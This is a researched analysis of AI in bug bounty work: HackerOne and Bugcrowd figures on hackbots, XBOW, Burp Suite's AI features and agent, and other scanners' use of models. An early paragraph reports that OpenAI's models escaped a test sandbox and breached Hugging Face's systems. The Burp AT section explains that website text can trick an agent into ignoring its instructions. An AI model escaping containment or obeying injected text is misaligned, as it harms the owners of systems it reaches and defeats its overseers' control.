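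Ziegler has the better argument on recovery from errors, because the TiTiler agent got past repeated failures on its own. His examples can't show how reliable the system is, because XBOW described two successful runs against TiTiler without saying how many failed. Dividing the work among many agents may well make a system more reliable than any one of its agents, but only repeated trials of the whole system can show by how much. The UK AI Security Institute measured success rates on a simulated network attack, though for models rather than for XBOW's system. Both models that completed the attack failed in most of their runs, so by spring 2026 long sequences were possible but not yet reliable.

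The experts' statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack is now out of date. OpenAI has disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*, July 2026).

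## Figures and surveys from the bug bounty platforms

Bug bounty platforms see every report submitted to them, including rejected ones, while AI companies choose which of their finds to write up. HackerOne has published one set of figures on hackbots as a group, and both HackerOne and its rival Bugcrowd survey researchers about AI. However, the platforms also choose what to publish, and they sell products that address the trends they describe.

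### Hackbots in HackerOne's 2025 figures

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025 and gives a validity rate of 49% for all hackbot reports. Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, reports that hackbots submitted more than 1,100 reports and that 78% of the valid ones were XSS. HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents in its October press release. These figures are consistent, since 560 valid reports at a rate of 49% imply about 1,140 submissions.

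The count covers only autonomous agents and excludes the far larger number of people who use AI as a tool and submit the results under their own names.

HackerOne counted about 84,900 valid reports on the whole platform that year, so hackbots contributed roughly 1 in 150. The platform's mix of flaws was very different from theirs:

| Class | Valid reports | Share of all valid reports | Change in a year | Average reward per valid report |
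|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | 13,197 | 15.5% | −14% | $635 |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | 10.3% | +18% | $1,001 |
| Information disclosure | 8,013 | 9.4% | −2% | $584 |
| IDOR | 6,016 | 7.1% | +29% | $1,265 |
| Business logic errors | 2,001 | 2.4% | +19% | $1,131 |
| SQL injection | 1,213 | 1.4% | −23% | $1,074 |
| Code injection | 1,043 | 1.2% | −1% | $1,645 |
| SSRF | 822 | 1.0% | about 0 | $1,851 |

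The averages come from dividing each class's total rewards by its valid reports, which probably include unpaid ones from VDPs.

XSS made up about 16% of all valid reports on the platform and 78% of valid reports from hackbots. Hackbots therefore sent about 440 valid XSS reports, or 1 in 30 of the total for XSS, but fewer than 1 in 500 of the valid reports of other kinds. XSS earned about half as much per report as IDOR.

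HackerOne expects hackbots to speed up the decline of XSS and SQL injection, but they can hardly have started it. The platform received about 2,100 fewer valid XSS reports than in the previous year, and that drop is several times the total number of reports hackbots sent.

### Why hackbots found so much XSS

HackerOne attributes the 78% figure to hackbots being good, much like traditional scanners, at matching patterns and finding surface-level flaws such as reflected XSS. That may be true, but one would expect roughly the same figure from hunters with no special talent for XSS if they reported only flaws that a machine can confirm.

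Four classes in the table usually leave a trace that ordinary code can check: XSS, SQL injection, code injection and SSRF. HackerOne received 16,275 valid reports in these classes, mostly from people, and 81% were XSS. So a hackbot that looked only for these four classes and found them in the same proportions would have reported a slightly higher share of XSS than the hackbots did. The comparison is rough because HackerOne's table doesn't list open redirects, path traversal or XXE, which would lower the 81%. Still, it supports Dolan-Gavitt's explanation that XBOW reported a lot of XSS because XSS is so common.

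Hackbots kept to such classes partly because operators had little to gain from reports they couldn't prove, since invalid ones lost them points. Prins expected strong validation to become a defining feature of every successful hackbot. An agent might have flagged many possible access control flaws in 2025 that its operator never submitted.

The other possible reason is limited ability, and the platform figures don't show how much each reason contributes. BountyBench offers some evidence of limited ability, because the agents it tested rarely found a flaw without a hint. But the test covered many kinds of flaw, so it doesn't show that access control was a particular weakness. A fairer trial would give hackbots several accounts on a live site and a description of what each account is allowed to do, then count the access control flaws they found and missed.

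### The overlap with XBOW's own figures

XBOW's published record and HackerOne's hackbot statistics both show a validity rate of 49%, but they are probably not independent measurements, because most of the reports are likely the same. This is an inference from the dates and totals, since HackerOne hasn't broken its figures down by hackbot.

XBOW began submitting reports in autumn 2024 and had sent nearly 1,060 by late June 2025, a few days before HackerOne's reporting year ended. If HackerOne counted all of them, XBOW produced about 93% of the roughly 1,140 hackbot submissions. HackerOne may have started counting only in February 2025, when it formally admitted hackbots. Even then, the 885 reports XBOW sent in the 90 days before its announcement would make up about 78% of the total.

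HackerOne probably doesn't count duplicates as valid, because XBOW's accepted reports and duplicates alone came to 641, more than the 560 or so valid reports HackerOne credits to all hackbots. If so, HackerOne's 49% measures nearly the same thing as XBOW's rate for new, valid flaws, although XBOW's figure leaves out undecided reports and HackerOne's may not.

It also sets a minimum for how much of XBOW's work was XSS. If XBOW sent at least 78% of the hackbot reports and a similar share of the valid ones, at least about 70% of its valid reports must have been XSS for the overall XSS share to reach 78%, even if the other hackbots reported only XSS. In the Docker Hub experiment, the XSS share was only about half.

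HackerOne's 49% therefore says little about hackbots other than XBOW. A hackbot without XBOW's validators and human reviewers could do much worse.

### Submissions and valid reports in 2026

HackerOne has since published several figures for the whole platform:

| Period | What HackerOne counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | Valid reports | About 84,900, up 7% on the previous year |
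| March 2026 | Submissions | A record high, after growth of 76% in a year |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Valid reports | 92,194, up about 9% |
| July to September 2026 | Submissions | Up 130% in a year and 22% on the previous quarter |

Lee dates the surge to February 2026, when more advanced models came out, and calls January the end of a "human-only submission era". That phrase can't be literally true, because hackbots had sent more than 1,100 reports by mid-2025, and Prins wrote that summer that people using AI tools were submitting more hallucinated flaws. February is better understood as when AI began to change the platform's total volume.

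HackerOne wrote in its April 2026 press release that about 25% of findings were confirmed exploitable and that this rate had held steady during the surge. If so, for every 1,000 submissions a year earlier, about 250 would have been exploitable flaws, compared with about 440 of the 1,760 submitted now. Organisations would learn of many more real flaws, but the number of reports they had to reject would also have grown, from about 750 to 1,320.

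The annual totals cast doubt on this. If valid reports had also been 76% higher than a year earlier from February to June, and unchanged in the other seven months, the year's total would have been about 112,000. HackerOne (2026) reports 92,194 on the page that presents its 2026 research report.

The gap of nearly 20,000 may exist because analysts had not finished with many of the spring reports, or because the share of valid reports fell after March. Duplicates could also account for much of it, since a second report of a real flaw may count as exploitable but not as a new valid report. Lee writes that several researchers often run AI tools over the same open-source code, which produces more duplicates. In November 2026 he reported that the ratio of useful reports to noise was improving, but he gave no percentage.

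Some of the growth has little to do with attacks on live websites. Reports of flaws in source code tripled in the year to June 2026, and Lee names programs with open-source code in scope among the hardest hit. Hunters in these programs can have a model read the code without sending requests to a running site, which is quite different from XBOW's work on HackerOne.

Reported flaws appear to have become slightly more serious. According to the April press release, 32% were critical or high-severity, compared with 26 to 28% in the past. That earlier range is consistent with the 2025 report, in which 23,700 of the 84,900 valid reports, or 28%, had those ratings.

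The number of valid but unresolved reports grew by 131% from 2024 to 2026, even though the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62. That average covers only resolved reports, so it can fall while the hardest cases stay open. Part of the backlog must predate the AI surge, which began only five months before the reporting year ended.

HackerOne's figures on the speed of repairs are hard to reconcile. The April press release reports a 19% improvement in a year, while the 2026 report gives 61% over two years for critical flaws. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, its chief executive, Sprague (2026), puts the improvement for critical flaws at roughly 70% in the past year. The periods and definitions may differ, but none of the figures is precise enough to show how well owners are coping.

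The April press release, the page for the 2026 report and Lee's November update don't give a newer validity rate for hackbots alone. The 25% isn't a substitute because it covers people as well as agents, and "confirmed exploitable" may be a stricter test than "valid". An owner can accept a report of a weak security setting that nobody has shown how to exploit. For the same reason, the figures don't show that hackbots were twice as accurate as other hunters.

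A hackbot-only rate would also be harder to measure now. In mid-2025, HackerOne could point to a small group of known agents, but anyone can now run a capable agent and submit its findings from an ordinary account. The platform would have to rely on what hunters disclose or guess how they work.

### Flaws found by AI and flaws in AI products

HackerOne's best-known statistic from 2025 is a 210% increase in valid "AI vulnerability reports". These reports describe flaws in AI products, and a person or a hackbot could have written them. The largest increase, 540%, was in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI product reads. About 35% of the additional reports concerned safety problems such as unethical use or unreliable output, which are very different from the website flaws that XBOW looks for.

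The 210% increase in the headline of HackerOne's press release does not measure growth in hackbot reports, since HackerOne had no hackbot figures for the previous year. Readers could still conclude that these reports had tripled, because the headline places the increase next to the "Rise of AI Autonomy". The hackbots' 49% is the share of their submitted reports that proved valid. SecurityBrief called it a "success rate", which readers could mistake for the share of attacks that succeeded. That share must have been far lower, since agents make many attempts for each flaw they find.

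According to the 2026 report, valid reports about AI products grew by 222% in two years. They grew by 210% in the first of those years, so they grew by only about 4% in the second, if both editions count in the same way. Submissions of all kinds rose sharply that year, so the surge that HackerOne attributes to AI tools can't have come mainly from flaws in AI products.

### What researchers and customers say

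In July and August 2025, HackerOne surveyed 1,825 researchers who had each submitted at least one valid report since June 2024. When it asked which vulnerabilities AI tools were weakest at identifying, 58% chose business logic flaws. Each of the other options, which included authorization issues and multi-step exploits, was chosen by 39% or less.

Most respondents probably hadn't tested an autonomous agent, since only 23% built or used an automated one. They used AI mainly for writing reports (69%), producing proofs of concept (50%), and writing or refining exploit code (47%). The survey reflects experience with AI assistants more than with systems like XBOW. An assistant that knows nothing about the company would struggle particularly with business logic flaws.

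Two-thirds of respondents expected hackbots to improve researchers' work over the next three years, 43% saw them mainly as tools for finding simple bugs, and 12% thought they would replace human hackers.

HackerOne's 2026 survey was much smaller, with 408 active researchers. In the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague said that 85% were building their AI skills, 68% felt that AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72% named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category.

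Platform data only partly support this account. Valid business logic reports rose by 19% in the year to June 2025, but IDOR reports rose by 29%, and business logic still made up only 2.4% of the total. Total rewards for business logic flaws fell by 5% even though reports increased, so the average reward fell by about 20%. The average for XSS rose by about 8%. These figures predate the 2026 surge. Sprague says that easy findings now pay less, but she gives no figures by vulnerability class.

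Surveys of active researchers also exclude the people most likely to have lost out. The 2026 sample would not include someone who used to earn money from simple XSS flaws and quit when agents began to find them first. The 68% who have moved to harder bugs are therefore a share of only the researchers who stayed.

Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) draws on more than 2,000 responses from hackers on its platform. The share using generative AI rose from 64% in 2023 to 77% in 2024 and 82% in 2025. HackerOne's figure for 2025 is lower, at 67% in its report and 70% in its press release, even though its question was broader and covered "AI or automation tools". In Bugcrowd's survey, 27% believed AI outperforms hackers, up from 22% a year earlier, and 74% believed AI makes hacking more valuable.

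Bugcrowd's respondents describe using AI as an assistant that summarises scan results, explains unfamiliar software and reads messy code. OxMoose, a hacker who contributed to the report, has agents draft his own reports but says that giving a model a live target "arguably crosses a line" until its work is fully authorised and open to audit.

Customer surveys are smaller still, with only 99 respondents in HackerOne's 2025 survey. HackerOne describes 63% of them as cautiously optimistic about hackbots, but a sample of this size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. In 2026, HackerOne surveyed 111 security leaders, not all of them customers, at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these, 70% said confirmed findings were reaching their backlog faster than their teams could fix them. HackerOne warns against comparing these results directly with earlier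 years because the samples differ.

### Figures from Wordfence and YesWeHack

Wordfence, which runs a bounty program for flaws in WordPress-related software, asks researchers to state whether they used AI. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share who said yes rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in spring 2026. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers have no financial reason to lie.

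The number of submissions to Wordfence rose by 453% from October 2025. If 16% of reports involved AI at the start of that period as well, then for every 100 reports in October, there would have been 553 by spring, and the number using AI would have risen from 16 to about 365. Reports with declared AI use would then account for about three-quarters of the growth. The other reports would also have more than doubled, from 84 to about 188, which suggests either that some researchers don't disclose AI use or that something besides AI also increased submissions.

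Wordfence's increase began before February 2026, which is another reason to doubt a sharp division between human and AI submissions. Wordfence collects the information needed to compare validity rates for the two groups but doesn't report the rates separately. That comparison would be more useful than another survey, because both groups look for flaws in the same kind of software under the same rules.

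YesWeHack, a European platform with about 130,000 hunters, rated 12% of its 2025 reports critical, 31% high, 49% medium and 8% low (YesWeHack, 2026). Critical and high reports together made up 43%, compared with 28% at HackerOne. Platforms attract different programs and may rate flaws differently, so the difference doesn't show that YesWeHack's hunters are better or use AI less.

Public programs make up 9% of YesWeHack's programs but receive 35% of its reports, so an average public program gets about five times as many as an average private one. Anyone can submit to a public program, including people who only run a tool. Lee reports that on HackerOne, too, the AI surge has affected public programs more than private ones. The owner of a private program may therefore have seen much less of the surge than the platform-wide growth suggests.

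### The platforms' commercial interest

HackerOne published the 76% rise in submissions as part of its launch of h1 Validation, a service that determines which reported flaws are exploitable. On the page for its 2026 report, the company links to its remediation product after the finding that backlogs are outgrowing repair teams. A platform can profit both from the additional reports that AI brings and from the demand they create for help with sorting.

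Platforms also need human hunters to stay. Sprague argues that AI makes them indispensable, Bugcrowd describes an era of "human-augmented intelligence", and YesWeHack says it uses AI to augment experts rather than replace them. The platforms survey hunters about the hunters' own future, and the answers suit this message. The data may still be accurate, and some of it is unflattering. HackerOne disclosed that about half of hackbot reports were invalid and that its customers' backlogs had more than doubled.

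Sprague's main evidence that AI isn't displacing people is that researchers earned more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. But HackerOne pays for a valid flaw whether a person or an agent found it. The increase shows that owners are buying more findings, and payouts would rise in the same way if agents were doing most of the work.

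## AI features in Burp Suite and other commercial scanners

Most bug bounty hunters who use AI use it inside tools they already have, such as Burp Suite, rather than running an autonomous agent. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 36% of researchers named Burp AI, a set of features that PortSwigger had released only a few months earlier. The figure is hard to interpret because the features vary widely, from one that can send attacks to a website to one that only explains what a cookie is for.

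PortSwigger sells Burp in two main forms. Burp Suite Professional is a desktop program for people who test websites largely by hand. Burp Suite DAST scans an organisation's own sites with less human involvement.

### From five features to an agent

Thirty testers tried Burp's first AI features in a private trial in November 2024 (Warren, *Behind the Scenes of Burp AI*, 2025). On 31 March 2025, Coen announced five features for all users of Burp Suite Professional in *Welcome to the next generation of Burp Suite* (2025). That August, PortSwigger added an agent to Repeater, the tool testers use to edit and resend a single request (*Professional / Community 2025.8*, 2025). Burp AT, an agent that can plan and carry out a larger investigation, entered public beta on 27 July 2026. PortSwigger (2026) announced an enterprise version on 5 November.

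The table sorts the features by what they do. Most details in the last column come from the 6 November 2026 version of PortSwigger's *AI trust and data handling*.

| Feature | First release | Main job | What starts it | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | March 2025 | Explains | The user highlights part of a message | The highlighted text and its location |
| Generated logins | March 2025 | Sets up a scan | The user enters a login address, username and password | The page's text, details of its fields and buttons, and a screenshot |
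| Access control filter | March 2025 | Checks findings | The scanner suspects that a page is open to the wrong people | A screenshot of the page |
| Explore Issue | March 2025 | Checks findings, and may find related flaws | The user selects a scanner finding | Details of the finding, with the request and response behind it |
| AI for extensions | March 2025 | Depends on the extension | The extension | Whatever the extension sends |
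| Agent in Repeater | August 2025 | Finds, checks or explains | The user types an instruction | The instruction, any notes, and the request and response |
| Automatic validation in Burp Suite DAST | Limited beta by May 2026, on sale from version 2026.8.2 | Checks findings | A scan ends with findings that meet the user's criteria | The same as Explore Issue, plus the scan and site numbers |
| Burp AT | July 2026 | Finds, checks or explains | An instruction or, for enterprises, a schedule | The conversation, any attached material and the result of every tool it uses |

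In an ordinary scan, Burp's conventional tests still search for flaws. The model helps the scanner log in beforehand or checks the issues the scanner has flagged. Only the agents and some extensions can look for flaws that no conventional test has flagged.

In July 2026, PortSwigger's *AI features* still distinguished Burp AI, which helps within individual tools, from Burp AT, which plans its own work. That distinction is now less clear. According to the 27 November version of *AI trust and data handling*, Professional users who ask for an explanation or choose to explore a finding now start a Burp AT task. PortSwigger selects the models, currently from OpenAI and Anthropic, and users can't choose between them. It can also replace models without a Burp update, so a feature that did well in a test one month may behave differently the next.

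### Explaining, logging in and following up

Explainer is the simplest feature. A tester highlights an unfamiliar header, cookie or piece of script, and the model explains it and points out possible security problems. The original version received only the highlighted text and the type of message it came from, so it could describe what a cookie of that kind usually does, but not how the rest of the application used it.

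AI-generated login sequences help a scan reach pages behind a login form. The model works out which fields to fill in and which buttons to press, and Burp saves the steps for the scanner to replay. Burp replaces the real username and password with placeholders before it sends anything to the model. A generated sequence can still fail, although PortSwigger claims in *AI features (Burp AI)* that generating it eliminates "the possibility of human error". If the login fails, the scan tests only the public pages, and the short list of findings may falsely reassure the tester.

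Explore Issue starts from an issue the scanner has already reported. TheSecMaster's *Finding Web Application Vulnerabilities with Burp AI* gives the example of an SQL injection in a product category parameter. When the tester clicks a button, the model tries to confirm the injection, list the database tables and extract user data. Burp logs each request and response, and the tester can pause the work or take over a request. At the end, Burp summarises what the model achieved.

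A hunter who shows that an injection exposes customer data may earn more than one who reports a database error. Explore Issue can therefore make a finding more valuable even if it finds no new vulnerabilities. A hunter on a live site would need to watch the tool closely, since extracting data can expose real customers' records. XBOW's agents avoid this by making the database pause instead of extracting data.

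Testers can use the agent in Repeater without a scanner finding. *Welcome to AI pentesting* (Coen, 2025) suggests asking it to test whether a function is vulnerable to stored XSS. The agent writes test inputs, sends them and analyses the responses. It can also try to get an input past a filter, or turn a harmless demonstration into an exploit that shows the damage to the business. But the tester has already picked the request and guessed the type of flaw, which is a large part of a hunter's skill. XBOW's agents also receive a narrow objective, but another AI agent usually sets it.

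### One access control finding, from alert to filter

Access control flaws are hard to confirm with ordinary code, so checking for them is a natural use for a model that can interpret a page. These flaws are also a growing part of bug bounty work. According to a PortSwigger press release on Business Wire, IDOR reports grew by 116% over five years and reports of improper access control by 66%.

TheSecMaster describes how to set up Burp's filter. The tester gives the scanner a login, has it crawl the site both logged in and logged out, and switches on the filter. Suppose the site is an online shop that shows customers their past orders at the address /account/orders:

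1. The scanner logs in as a customer and finds the page.
2. It requests the same address without logging in. The server returns a page instead of refusing, so the scanner raises an alert.
3. Burp sends the model a screenshot of the page that came back.
4. The model judges whether the page exposes anything private.
5. If the screenshot shows only a login form, Burp drops the alert. If it shows the customer's name and orders, Burp reports the flaw.

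The tester sees only alerts that the model has accepted. TheSecMaster's example report describes a page that was accessible without a login but appears to contain a particular user's content. TheSecMaster still advises testers to check critical findings by hand.

The screenshot doesn't show whether the owner meant the data to be public. The model might report a public staff directory as a flaw or, worse, mistake a leaked customer file for a public directory and dismiss a serious finding.

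Comparing logged-in and logged-out visits can't reveal an IDOR that lets one customer open another's orders, because the server may correctly refuse anyone who hasn't logged in. TheSecMaster lists IDOR among the findings that the filter checks, but the scanner would need a second account to raise such an alert.

The filter can only remove alerts, so it can't find flaws that the scanner missed, and it adds to the missed flaws whenever it removes an alert about a real one. It may still help indirectly, because a vendor can use a more sensitive test if the filter keeps false alarms manageable.

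Each check also uses AI credits, PortSwigger's unit of payment. If the credits run out during a scan, Burp pauses and prompts the user, or continues without the filter if the user has chosen that setting. Two scans of the same site can therefore give different results depending on the account balance.

PortSwigger still listed the filter as a feature of Professional on 11 November 2026. The 27 November version of *AI trust and data handling* no longer mentions the filter or the screenshot it sends, so its place in the reorganised product is unclear.

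### Automatic validation in Burp Suite DAST

Burp Suite DAST has a feature called AI-enhanced scanning that automatically validates doubtful findings after the conventional scan has finished. According to PortSwigger's *Burp AI*, the model uses the scanner's evidence to plan and carry out its own tests. It is not allowed to use certain request types that commonly change or delete data, including PUT and DELETE, or SQL commands that could destroy data. These restrictions make it safer, but may prevent it from confirming a flaw that lets a stranger delete someone's account.

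Customers choose which findings the model investigates. According to PortSwigger's *Configuring AI-enhanced scanning*, the Standard setting covers all high-severity findings, plus medium-severity ones that the scanner rated Tentative. The Extended setting adds the remaining medium-severity findings and the less certain low-severity ones. Investigating more findings can lengthen the scan.

The model can't investigate findings that depend on Burp Collaborator, an outside server that records when a target contacts it. Burp uses Collaborator to detect SSRF and some forms of SQL injection that produce no visible response. Contact from the target is good evidence that something happened, so these findings need confirmation less than other alerts do. But the customer still has to work out by hand what an attacker could do with the flaw.

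PortSwigger's *Viewing AI-enhanced scan results* lists two possible outcomes of an investigation, "Issue confirmed" and "Inconclusive". PortSwigger warns that an inconclusive finding isn't necessarily false and needs manual testing. For a confirmed finding, the customer sees the evidence, the possible impact and the steps to reproduce the issue next to the scanner's original result. Customers can also start an investigation manually, but a new investigation overwrites the old result, so Burp won't show whether two runs disagreed.

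Keeping the doubtful findings matters a great deal if the model makes mistakes. The table shows how much difference it would have made in Sun and colleagues' test, where a language model checked the findings of an older version of Burp:

| How the software treats rejected findings | Findings the user sees | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI check | 91 | 70 | 21 |
| It deletes them | 65 | 54 | 11 |
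| It labels them inconclusive | 65 confirmed | 54 | 11 |
| | 26 inconclusive | 16 | 10 |

Deleting the rejected findings raises the share of real ones from 77% to 83%, but the user loses 16 real flaws. With labels, the user can start with the 65 confirmed findings and still check the other 26, most of which are real. PortSwigger's current models may do much better than this one, but labels are still useful if a model rejects any real flaws, because a person can recover them.

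### What Burp AT may do

A tester gives Burp AT a goal in ordinary language, such as mapping an unfamiliar site or testing for one class of flaw. The agent chooses among Burp's tools, sends requests, reads the results and decides what to do next. It can also split the work into parallel tasks. PortSwigger's *Professional / Community 2026.7.1* (2026) introduced three modes. In Manual mode, the tester sets permissions tool by tool. Smart mode allows routine steps and requires approval for risky ones, while Autonomous mode requires approval only for a few high-impact tools.

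When Burp AT finds a flaw, it records the requests and responses behind it. A later release, *Professional / Community 2026.8* (2026), added highlighting of the relevant evidence. Whereas XBOW uses validators, PortSwigger leaves the final check to the tester and advises in *Burp AT* that users treat each finding as "a lead to verify". A careless hunter could submit the lead to a program without verifying it.

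PortSwigger also claims that Burp AT gives consistent, repeatable results because Burp's own tools are deterministic, meaning they behave the same way every time. A single tool may give repeatable results, but a language model decides which tools to use and what to send, and its choices can vary between runs. Codex, for example, solved partly different sets of XBOW's challenges in two runs with the same model. A tester who replays a request that Burp AT saved will probably get the same response, but running the whole task again may find different flaws.

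In *Introducing Burp AT*, Hutchings (2026) describes a professional tester in the closed beta who had four days for an engagement and 66,000 lines of compressed JavaScript to examine, far too much to read by hand. Burp AT analysed the code and helped to find a critical vulnerability that would otherwise have gone untested for at least another year. Such an agent is plausibly good at searching code for forgotten server functions, which could also help bounty hunters, since websites send this kind of code to every visitor. But PortSwigger chose the example and doesn't say what type of flaw it was, how much the tester contributed or how often similar searches found nothing.

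For a bounty hunter, the limits on an agent matter as much as its ability, because testing a system outside a program's scope can break the program's rules. Burp uses ordinary code to check the agent's requests against the scope. This is more reliable than telling the model to stay in scope, since a website can contain text that tricks the model into ignoring its instructions. In IT Brief UK's report on the launch, PortSwigger's chief executive, Dafydd Stuttard, said "Burp controls what it can actually do".

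Burp AT can run scripts that can contact websites directly, without a scope check. On 6 November, PortSwigger wrote that running a script always required the user's approval. By 27 November, it had narrowed this claim to custom scripts, because in Smart mode the scripts supplied with its "skills" (testing techniques from its own researchers) run without approval. A hunter can avoid the problem by turning off the scripting tools.

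Enterprise customers can choose a guided test, in which a person directs the agent through a chat, or an autonomous one that starts on a schedule. The agent works from PortSwigger's servers and can't change the scope or write its own scripts, but the supplied scripts can bypass scope checks. It also ignores scan freeze windows, periods when a customer has told Burp not to scan, and some of its requests bypass traffic limits. An autonomous test could therefore change data on a live site when the owner expected no testing.

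### Extensions and outside models

Extensions are small programs that add functions to Burp. Through PortSwigger's Montoya API, an extension can send a prompt to a model and use the answer without a separate account at an AI company. PortSwigger's *What's new in Burp Suite Professional* describes two such extensions by the company's researcher Gareth Heyes. Shadow Repeater generates and tests new variants of attack inputs, which can help find new flaws, and Document My Pentest records the tester's work.

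The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other software, lets an outside model use Burp as a tool. Fun of Cybersecurity's *Tutorial* (2026) explains how to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 control a browser whose traffic passes through Burp. Through a second connection, Claude can inspect the recorded requests, change one and send it again, as a person would in Repeater. This lets the model look for flaws that Burp's scanner has no test for. The tutorial uses PortSwigger's training sites, so it doesn't show how well the setup works on a live target.

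Burp Suite DAST gives an outside model a narrower role. The MCP server in PortSwigger's *DAST 2026.8.2* (2026) lets the model start and cancel scans, read findings, change their status and produce reports. Actions that change anything need confirmation. These functions don't include sending individual test requests, so the conventional scanner still searches for vulnerabilities. ZAP (2026), a free open-source scanner, announced an early test version of a similar connection in April 2026. Its users can ask an assistant such as ChatGPT to crawl an application, run a scan and collect the alerts.

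An MCP connection makes it harder to attribute a finding to a product. If Claude finds an access control flaw by changing a request in Burp, the idea came from Claude, but Burp sent the request. The hunter might reasonably report in a survey that they used Claude, Burp or both.

### How other vendors use models

Rapid7's scanner, InsightAppSec, uses a model to filter the results of its conventional attack tests. The model doesn't enable the scanner to detect any new class of flaw. Rapid7's *AI-Enhanced Attack Modules* explains that the software removes suspected false positives from the results, so customers can't review them. Customers have to compare a scan run with the filter to one run without it to see what was removed.

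Customers choose which attack tests to filter. They can also let Rapid7 turn on filters for more tests as these become available. If they do, a scan may start hiding a new kind of finding without the customer specifically choosing to hide it. The feature works only with Rapid7's cloud scanners and isn't available in every region.

A model can also expand a scanner's coverage without assessing its findings. In fAST Dynamic, a scanner from Black Duck, formerly part of Synopsys, a language model and image recognition automate the login. According to Synopsys' *Use AI-assisted Authentication (Early Access)*, the customer provides a login address, a username and password and, if necessary, details for a second login step. As with Burp's generated logins, the model only gives the conventional tests access to more pages, where they may find more flaws of the kinds they already cover.

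More recent products put an agent in charge of the testing. Intruder announced one on July 16, 2026, PortSwigger on July 27 and Invicti (2026) on July 30. Intruder (2026) connects its agents to the customer's source code, so they can look for weaknesses there as well as on the website. That should help, since XBOW's agents did worse when they lost access to either the code or the running site. But a customer's results with access to the code would be a poor guide to what the same agents could do in a bug bounty program, where hunters rarely have it.

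Pentera Apps comes closer to XBOW's approach. According to The Hacker News' *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026), a fixed program controls the AI, logs its actions and produces an exploit script that can be rerun to confirm each finding. As with XBOW's validators, this kind of proof works better for XSS and SQL injection than for access control.

Mistakes have different consequences in these products. If a filter like Rapid7's wrongly removes a real flaw from the results, the customer never sees it. A failed login leaves part of the site untested, which the customer can discover by checking which pages the scan reached. An agent that reports a nonexistent flaw wastes somebody's time, and one that sends a damaging request can disrupt the site.

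### The missing error rates

In *Burp AI capabilities*, PortSwigger claims that its filter lets Burp detect broken access control "with significantly more accuracy", but gives no false positive or missed-bug rate. Its instructions for automatic validation don't give the share of confirmed findings that are real, and Rapid7's page on its filter has no error rates either.

A filter can score well on accuracy while removing many of the real flaws from a report. Suppose a test raises 100 alerts, of which 10 are real, and a filter removes 80 of the 90 false alerts and 4 of the 10 real ones. The filter has classified 86 of the 100 alerts correctly, and the share of reported alerts that are real has risen from 10% to 38%. A vendor could truthfully advertise a dramatic improvement without mentioning that the customer no longer sees four of the ten real flaws.

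Customers can measure some of this themselves. With Rapid7, they can compare the two scans and check the missing findings by hand, although some differences may come from variation between the scans rather than from the filter. If they check 30 removed findings and all are false, up to about 10% of such findings could still be real flaws. Burp Suite DAST makes this check easier because it keeps inconclusive findings next to confirmed ones.

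Neither method reveals flaws that the scanner never flagged. To find out what it misses, customers would need to test it on a benchmark that the vendor hasn't used to develop the product. Running the scanner with and without AI would show how much the model adds, since the conventional tests may find most of the flaws by themselves.

PortSwigger's success stories can't fill this gap. Coen (2025) reports in *Two months of Burp AI* that the features had helped users win bug bounties, but doesn't give the number of bounties or the types of flaw. A tester in the closed beta of Burp AT called it "life changing". Such comments are good evidence that some professionals find the tools useful. These professionals may value the time saved on reading code or writing up results, even if the tools find no additional flaws.

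### Use, cost and data

PortSwigger wrote in June 2025 that thousands of testers had used Burp AI. That September, it reported more than 80,000 Burp users in total, so "thousands" could mean about 2% to 12% of them. HackerOne's 36% is much higher, but its survey covered researchers who had recently submitted a valid report, who are more likely to try new testing tools. Professional users could also try Burp's AI features for free at first, because each received 10,000 AI credits.

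GBHackers (2025) valued those credits at $5. At Codex's average cost with GPT-5.5, that would have paid for about seven attempts at XBOW's small challenges. PortSwigger's models and prices differ, but the free credits were enough for a trial and not for a long search of a large website. PortSwigger has since introduced subscriptions, and its Burp AT packages now include a monthly allowance. Burp Suite DAST customers must buy the AI features separately and can use them only in the cloud version. The MCP server comes with the ordinary subscription, but customers need an AI assistant to use it.

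Vendor surveys show higher use than PortSwigger's own numbers imply. *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that 55% of 500 leaders surveyed by Intruder said they used AI penetration testing. Intruder sells such a product, and respondents may have counted anything from a chatbot to an autonomous agent as AI testing. They worried more about data privacy and the safety of their live systems than about the quality of results.

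Burp AT doesn't remove sensitive information from requests, responses or attached files before sending them to PortSwigger and its AI providers. In the enterprise version, that information can include passwords and the session tokens that keep a user logged in. PortSwigger's contracts forbid the AI providers from keeping the data or training on it. PortSwigger stores the conversations with no fixed deletion date and reserves the right to use anonymised data to improve its AI features.

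Some testers use other tools for this reason. In *BurpSuite AI Pal*, mykalseceng calls Burp's AI features "solid" but built an extension that can use a model on the tester's own computer, partly to protect sensitive data. TrustedSec's *LLMHaxor Update* describes another tool that works with Burp and small local models, for testers who have no internet access or permission to install much software. These models keep the data on the tester's machine but are much less capable than those PortSwigger provides.

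## What program owners received and what they changed

Scanner vendors rarely publish error rates, but organisations that receive vulnerability reports see how many are wrong. Elastic and the open-source project curl published counts from 2025 and 2026. GitHub and Google gave few numbers but changed their terms. The reports sent to curl and those that Google stopped accepting concern open-source code, not live websites, so they are better evidence about AI-assisted reporting in general than about hackbots such as XBOW.

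### Three kinds of AI report

People use "AI report" for three different things:

| Kind | What the AI did | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Untested chatbot text | Wrote a claim that nobody tried out | A confident description, often with invented evidence |
| Human finding written up with AI | Wrote the text about a flaw that a person found | Polished text, usually with steps that work |
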